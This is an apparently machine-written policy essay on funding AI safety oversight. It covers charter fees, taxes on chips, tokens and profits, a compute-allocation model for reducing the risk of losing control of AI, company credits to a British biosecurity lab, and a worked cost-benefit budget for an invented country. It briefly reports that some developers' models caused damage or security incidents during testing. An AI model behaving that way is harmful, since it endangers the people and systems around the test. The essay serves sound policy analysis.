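A federal framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would also make companies pay, but through the charters they would need to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charter fees would fund the authority that supervises the companies. This would give the authority a financial reason to grant charters, a problem that a yearly assessment avoids.

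In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing body funded by AI companies and backed by the US government, with a majority of independent experts on its board. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Yet Anthropic's draft bill might let AI companies pay the salaries of the evaluators who decide whether there are grounds to halt a model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. A government could reduce the conflict by pooling the companies' money and assigning the evaluators itself, so that no company could choose or dismiss its own.

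### Taxes on developers and chips

Jones's January 2025 draft ends by asking, without answering, whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. A small levy would cover the budgets now under discussion. American AI investment was roughly $300 billion a year in Lashkari's comparison, so a levy of one-thirtieth of 1% would raise $100 million, the sum Obernolte suggested for CAISI, and one-third of 1% would raise $1 billion. Raising Jones's $310 billion would take a levy of more than 100%, and companies would stop investing long before the rate got that high.

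A tax meant only to raise money works best at a low rate on many buyers. A tax meant to make companies more careful has to rise with the danger, and most proposed taxes wouldn't. A chip tax is the same whether the chip forecasts the weather or trains a model that can find security flaws. A tax on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, falls mainly on everyday use and may miss a model that causes damage during testing, as OpenAI's did in July.

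Profit taxes raise nothing from unprofitable companies. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Tax breaks also reduce what profitable companies pay: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell chips, computing or AI products, received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of that concerned AI. Relying on ordinary taxpayers could also get harder, because about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and that revenue would shrink if AI replaced many workers.

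Few of the 2026 proposals would spend much on safety. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would tax digital advertising, AI use and AI firms' "excess profits", and start its fund with $30 billion from the Treasury. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) lists job programmes, help for small businesses and higher unemployment benefits among the fund's uses. The bill's stated aims include "mitigating harms" from AI, which might leave some room for safety work. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a token tax that would pay for housing, infrastructure and care. Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres would rise with their size (Jacobs, *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*). Her tax comes closest to taxing danger, since the most powerful models need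 the most computing, but its purpose is to offset electricity bills. In Europe, the head of the French developer Mistral wants a levy on AI providers' revenue to support culture, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the government half the shares in every AI company with annual gross receipts of at least $200 million and pay the public a yearly dividend, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026). Senator Angus King objected that the government would have a "built-in conflict of interest" whenever a new rule might reduce the profits of a company it part-owned (Chalfant, 2026, *Debatable*). His objection is especially strong for safety rules, because voters would see their dividend fall when a regulator delayed a product.

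### Whether customers or research should give up computing power

A government can also order a laboratory to put more of its own computing power into safety research. Gan built a model to work out whether that computing should come from customers, who would get less service, or from the laboratory's research into more capable models.

The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. A regulator tries to minimize the risk of losing control of AI, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of their service over the period, or about two months' worth, and no new ability may arrive more than a year late. If all the extra computing for safety is taken from customers at a steady rate, safety's share of computing rises from 5% to 14.8%, customers' share falls from 45% to 35.2%, and capability research stays at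 50%.

Taking a little more from capability research instead would cut the risk by 25% more, because dangerous abilities would arrive later and safety researchers would have longer to prepare. But it would also delay the end of development, when the laboratory can turn its research computers over to customers. How much customers lose from that delay depends on whether they could use the extra computers. The table shows how far Gan's measure of accumulated risk falls for each unit of service that customers lose.

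| After development ends | Customers give up computing | Capability research gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed computing | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none of it | 0.084 | 0.111 |

If the value of service rises with the square root of computing, the two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5% of all computing. Growth to that share from 35.2% would make their service 34% more valuable, which is the break-even gain. Growth to 95% would make it 64% more valuable (√(0.95/0.352) ≈ 1.64), while a return to only 45% would make it 13% more valuable.

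The answer can depend on how a laboratory divides its computing. If research takes more than about 64%, it is the better source, regardless of what customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that the computing should come from its capability research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's internal work, so research's share could be below the cut-off. If extra computing loses value to customers faster than the square root implies, research again becomes the better source.

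Gan's schedule puts the heaviest safety work at the start. The ratio of computing used for safety to computing used for customers then falls by at least 10% a month while neither share is at a limit. The schedule depends on the danger ending when development does, and on safety research not becoming much more productive as models improve.

The model contains no prices, so it can't show whether customers, shareholders or taxpayers would bear the financial cost. It covers one laboratory, represents that laboratory's rivals as a deadline, and assumes that the rule wouldn't change how many chips the company buys. Gan also doesn't compare a computing rule with a tax, so Jones's question about GPUs remains open.

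### Credits from companies

Companies are supporting Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab through donations. OpenAI promised £100 million in computing, credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help, according to a government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. At face value, these donations make up as much as two-thirds of the £300 million announced for the lab. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes to add philanthropic money.

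Those companies also need the British government's good opinion. AISI tests leading models before release, and models from both companies were involved in security incidents during testing, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes. The ties are also personal. Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and welcomed the laboratory on the company's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Reid (2026), *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*.

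None of this shows that anyone has influenced a decision. The laboratory's main job is to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines, where its interests mostly match the companies'. A conflict would arise if its scientists found that a supplier's model made biological weapons easier to build. Publishing the result could hurt the supplier, which could respond by reducing the laboratory's access. Mint's column *AI oversight* praised AISI for having no commercial conflicts of interest, and Britain can preserve that advantage by leaving tests of the suppliers' models to AISI. The laboratory should also have the right to publish without a supplier's consent, and keep enough cash to buy another company's model. A much smaller contribution in cash, paid through the Treasury, would leave the laboratory freer than £200 million in credits.

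### When protection depends on the weakest country

Countries' reasons to pay for protection vary with the type of protection. Containing a new pathogen depends mostly on the weakest contributor, because a virus that goes undetected in one country can reach all the others. A country with good surveillance therefore gains little by improving it further and may gain far more by paying for a laboratory abroad.

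Suppose a $100 million network of laboratories in a poor country would cut the chance of a pandemic like Covid by 0.1 percentage points. If such a pandemic would cost that country $50 billion, the network is worth only $50 million to it, so it won't build one. Cutler and Summers estimated that Covid would cost the United States $16 trillion. At that cost, the network is worth $16 billion to Americans. But Europe and Japan would gain too, so each rich country would prefer that another one paid.

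The Pandemic Fund pays for this kind of work through grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers in low- and middle-income countries. In its first round in 2023, countries asked for more than $2.5 billion and the fund awarded $338 million. At its launch, the United States and the European Union had each promised about $450 million. Indonesia promised $50 million, which was about twice the American contribution as a share of GDP. Indonesia was hosting the G20 at the time, and prestige probably explains part of its generosity.

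The fund sought another $2 billion in 2024. The United States offered up to $667 million, a third of the target, if Congress provided the money. All other donors together pledged roughly $300 million. Contributions are voluntary, and countries get the same protection however little they give. The International Atomic Energy Agency avoids some of this free-riding by charging its members for its regular budget on a scale based largely on national income, much as CERN does. The United States pays about a quarter of that budget.

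### When protection depends on the strongest country

A vaccine needs to be invented only once, so the best single effort determines the level of protection. A country with enough at stake will fund that effort by itself. In their first year, Covid vaccines were worth $30 billion a day to Americans. At that rate, a $10 billion development programme would repay the United States if it brought the vaccines eight hours sooner, whatever other governments did. Free-riding by other countries therefore matters less for safety, though they still avoid paying their share.

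Free riding between countries becomes dangerous when no country has enough at stake to pay alone. It can also cause delay when more than one country does. If a vaccine costs $10 billion and is worth $15 billion to each of two countries, either could go ahead, but both may wait for the other and lose months. Agreeing in advance to split the cost solves both problems. The agreement should also cover factories, because the country that pays for the invention will usually serve its own people first.

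AI safety involves both problems. A reliable method for controlling advanced systems would be like the vaccine, so the United States has reason to fund the search even if nobody else does. Keeping dangerous models contained depends more on the least careful developer. Hassabis wants his testing standards to cover every leading model, wherever it comes from, but TechCentral points out that he doesn't explain how a US-based body would make Chinese companies comply. Rich countries can pay for a poor country's disease laboratories, but China isn't short of money, so the United States would have to offer it something else, such as equal limits on American companies.

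## One budget worked from start to finish

This example uses an invented country of 50 million people, whose finance ministry must decide whether to fund a programme to manage the risks of one dangerous technology. The programme would pay for a testing office, research grants and a secure laboratory. Every figure in the table is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real ministry would have to justify each one.

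| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| GDP | $2.5tn |
| Value of a statistical life | $5m |
| Chance that the technology kills everyone in the country within ten years, without the programme | 0.5% |
| Share of that risk the programme removes | 1% |
| First year's budget | $75m |
| Growth in the budget | 30% a year for ten years |
| Uplift for overruns | 100% |

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is 100 times GDP per person, roughly the same multiple as in the United States. The ministry counts only benefits to the country's current residents, which excludes people abroad and people not yet born.

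### What the programme costs

The ten yearly budgets add up to

$75m × (1.3¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.3 = $3.2 billion

and the last is about $795 million. Growth of 30% is fast, but an office can probably manage it. If a quarter of the staff leave each year, about 42% of those at the end of any year have been there for less than 12 months.

| Year | Budget for the year | Total so far | Total so far with the uplift |
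|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $75m | $75m | $150m |
| 3 | $127m | $299m | $599m |
| 6 | $278m | $957m | $1.9bn |
| 10 | $795m | $3.2bn | $6.4bn |

All these sums are in today's prices. If the 30% included inflation of 2% a year, the last $795 million would buy only what $665 million buys now.

The Webb telescope and the Super Collider would have needed an uplift of about 100%. An uplift that large suits the laboratory better than the testing office. For salaries and grants, doubling the cost means assuming that each dollar buys half the work the planners expected.

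The ministry should keep the extra $3.2 billion itself and reduce it as the programme deals with particular problems. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) shows how. A £100 million engineering project starts with a £66 million uplift. Its planners then find a problem that would cost £30 million, and they spend £10 million to prevent it. The uplift falls to £36 million, and the expected total, including the £10 million, falls from £166 million to £146 million.

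### What the programme buys

A 0.5% chance of losing 50 million people is 250,000 expected deaths. Removing a hundredth of the risk avoids 2,500 of them, and

2,500 × $5m = $12.5 billion

That is about twice the $6.4 billion cost, so the programme passes the cost-benefit test. It would break even if it removed about 0.51% of the risk, or roughly 1,280 expected deaths.

The chance of catastrophe falls from 0.5% to 0.495%, a difference of one in 20,000, so no one could ever tell from the country's own history whether the programme had worked.

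### Changing one input at a time

| Change | Benefit | Cost | Benefit per $1 of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.5bn | $6.4bn | $1.96 |
| The risk is 0.05% | $1.25bn | $6.4bn | $0.20 |
| The programme removes 0.1% of the risk | $1.25bn | $6.4bn | $0.20 |
| The VSL is $2.5m | $6.25bn | $6.4bn | $0.98 |
| No uplift | $12.5bn | $3.2bn | $3.91 |
| Uplift of 200% | $12.5bn | $9.6bn | $1.30 |
| Discount rate of 3% | $9.3bn | $5.1bn | $1.81 |
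| Discount rate of 7% | $6.4bn | $3.9bn | $1.62 |
| Fees pay half | $12.5bn | $6.4bn | $1.96 |
| Protection builds up with spending | $4.4bn | $6.4bn | $0.69 |

The answer depends most on the size of the risk and the share of it that the programme removes, because these are the most uncertain inputs. The benefit is a product, so halving any input halves it. But agencies' VSLs rarely differ by more than a few times, while informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten or more, and nobody has measured the share that the programme removes. The uncertainty about costs is usually in between, though the American chemical weapons programme cost about 20 times its first estimate.

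With a risk of 0.05%, the programme would have to remove about 5% of that risk to break even. That might be possible if the risk is low because the danger is easy to control. The result depends only on the risk multiplied by the share removed, so two officials who disagree about both numbers can still agree on the budget.

Discounting matters less here than it did for Shulman and Thornley's package. The table delays the whole benefit by ten years, but the costs come late too, with nearly 60% of the money spent in the last three years. If the ministry had to pay the full $6.4 billion at the start, the programme would narrowly fail at a 7% discount rate.

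The choice between 3% and 7% depends on what the rate is for. The American 7% is meant to reflect what private capital earns before tax, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). Federal water projects had a separate rate of 3.125% that year. A government can therefore apply two rates to two kinds of protection, and should explain its choice in the budget paper. It should also avoid the market rates that OMB (2026) publishes for lease-purchase decisions, such as 3.7% on ten-year Treasury notes, because they include expected inflation and the budget is calculated in today's prices.

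If companies pay half the cost in fees, the country still uses $6.4 billion of people, buildings and computers, so the ratio doesn't change. The return on the government's own money does. HM Treasury's method subtracts the costs that fall outside the public sector from the benefit, and divides what is left by the public cost:

($12.5bn − $3.2bn) ÷ $3.2bn = 2.9

Dividing the whole benefit by only the public half of the cost gives 3.9, but this method can make a bad programme look good. If the programme removed only 0.4% of the risk, the benefit would be $5 billion, less than the total cost. The same calculation would still give $1.56 for each public dollar, while HM Treasury's method gives $0.56. Fees can make a good programme cheaper for taxpayers, but they can't make a programme worthwhile if its total cost exceeds its benefit.

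Fees may also help a little by reducing the need for taxes, which discourage work and investment. OMB's Circular A-94, the American guidance on public investment, has a section on this harm, called the excess burden. If it were 25 cents for every dollar raised, paying for everything from taxes would cost society $8.0 billion and lower the ratio to 1.56. With half from fees, the ratio would be 1.74, provided the fees did no similar harm.

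The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the original calculation assumes that the danger arrives only after all the money has been spent. Suppose instead that the catastrophe is equally likely in each of the ten years, and that protection grows in proportion to total spending so far until the programme removes 1% of the risk in the final year. The programme would then remove only about 0.36% on average, and it would fail. To average 1%, it would have to remove 2.8% by the end.

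Spending the same total evenly would raise the average to 0.55% and the benefit to $6.9 billion, just enough to pass. But the first year's budget would be about $320 million before the uplift, more than four times the original $75 million, and a new office would waste some of it. Protection that lasts beyond the tenth year would increase the benefit of both versions. A ministry that expects the danger soon has a good reason to start with more than $75 million, even if the budget then grows more slowly.

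### Why the sums are far below Jones's

Before the uplift, the programme costs 0.003% of GDP in its first year and 0.032% in its last. The uplift doubles both shares. Jones's floor of 1% of GDP would be $25 billion a year here, about 39 times the programme's average with the uplift. For a 0.5% risk, his full model gave 8.3% of GDP, or about $208 billion a year, though that figure falls to zero when the model applies the cost in every year.

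In Jones's model, spending rises until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. The ministry is asking whether the benefit of one programme is greater than its cost, which leaves open whether further programmes would also pass that test.

In this invented example, removing the whole risk would be worth $1.25 trillion, half a year's GDP. Suppose the ministry could keep buying $6.4 billion packages, each of which removed 1% of the remaining risk. The second would be worth $12.4 billion, and the value would keep falling until the 67th, the last to pay for itself. Together the 67 packages would remove 49% of the risk and cost about $428 billion, or 1.7% of GDP a year for ten years. That spending is above Jones's floor of 1% but only about a fifth of the 8.3% his full model gave for the same risk.

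If the second package removed only half as much as the first, its benefit of $6.25 billion would fall just short of its cost, and the ministry should stop at one. The first package returns about $2 for each dollar in both cases, so a minister can't use that ratio to decide whether the right total is $6.4 billion or $428 billion. That decision requires evidence on how quickly returns fall, and the cheapest way to get it is to fund the first package and measure what it does.

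Even if returns fell slowly, the country couldn't spend 1.7% of GDP well straight away. A $150 million budget growing 30% a year would take about 22 years to reach $43 billion.

The ministry also assumes that its money works 11 times as well as it would on Jones's baseline curve, where spending this share of GDP would remove about 0.09% of the risk, a benefit of $1.1 billion. The programme fails without a similarly optimistic assumption.

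### A one-page budget paper

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) reported complaints that British projects had weak strategic cases and that officials relied too heavily on benefit-cost ratios. Its worked examples now include a case where choosing by the ratio alone would have led to the wrong decision. A fictional government wants to cut pollution by 95% and chooses to expand its clean-up team, with benefits worth 2.3 times the cost. Continuing as before has a benefit-cost ratio of 3.0 but cuts pollution by only 60%. New technology also has a ratio of 3.0 but might not reach the target. Regulation has a ratio of 2.9 and costs the government much less, but it might drive investment away and leave fewer jobs for poorer households.

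A budget paper should therefore state the ratio, the other options and the effects that couldn't be priced. The template is filled in for the invented programme, assuming that fees cover half the cost and the discount rate is 3%.

| Figure to state | Entry for the invented programme |
|---|---|
| Purpose, with any mixed spending listed separately | Testing, safety research and one laboratory; nothing for developing the technology |
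| Yearly sums and price basis | $75m, growing 30% a year to $795m; today's prices |
| Estimated total, uplift and its source | $3.2bn plus 100%, making $6.4bn; based on large science projects |
| Risk without the programme, with its range and who estimated it | 0.5% over ten years; range 0.05% to 5%; assumed |
| Share of the risk removed, and the evidence | 1%; no direct evidence |
| People counted, VSL and discount rate | 50 million residents; $5m; 3% |
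| Discounted benefit and cost | $9.3bn and $5.1bn |
| Break-even | Removing 0.55% of the risk |
| Result with the least favourable risk estimate | Fails; returns $0.18 per $1 |
| Who pays | Developers' fees $3.2bn; taxes $3.2bn |
| Return on public money | $2.62 per $1 |
| Effects left out | Deaths abroad, future generations and smaller accidents prevented |
| Options compared | No programme; rules for companies; a larger first year |
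| Next decision | End of year 3, after at most $599m |

The date in the last row is valuable because the spending starts small, with about 9% of the money used by the end of year 3. Suppose the programme is equally likely to remove 2% of the risk or none of it, which averages 1% as before. If we knew by the end of year 3 which was true, stopping a useless programme would save about $5.8 billion, or $2.9 billion on average across the two cases.

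Results that clear are unlikely, so the paper should set conditions that an auditor can check. The percentages below are illustrative, and a ministry should set its own before the work starts, while nobody's job or reputation depends on it.

| Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Enlarge | The extra money passes the test by itself; the office spent at least 90% of last year's budget; fewer than half its staff are in their first year; outside testers confirm that companies fixed most of the serious faults it reported |
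| Hold | The office is short of staff or has money left over; costs are rising faster than the uplift allows; or the work is on schedule, but nobody can yet say whether it reduces the danger |
| End | The cost of finishing is more than the benefit still to come; the programme misses its conditions at two reviews running; the danger has passed; or rules for companies now give the same protection for less |

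The first condition for ending leaves out money already spent. At the end of year 6 the ministry will have paid $1.9 billion, and finishing will cost another $4.5 billion. Before discounting, the remaining work is worth funding if it will remove at least 0.36% of the original risk, whatever the first six years achieved.

An independent auditor should report on each condition, because the programme's managers would be judging their own jobs and the companies paying the fees might prefer a weaker tester. If the review is late, the budget should stay at the previous year's level, adjusted for inflation, until the review arrives. That keeps the trained staff and gives managers who want the next 30% a reason to supply the evidence on time.
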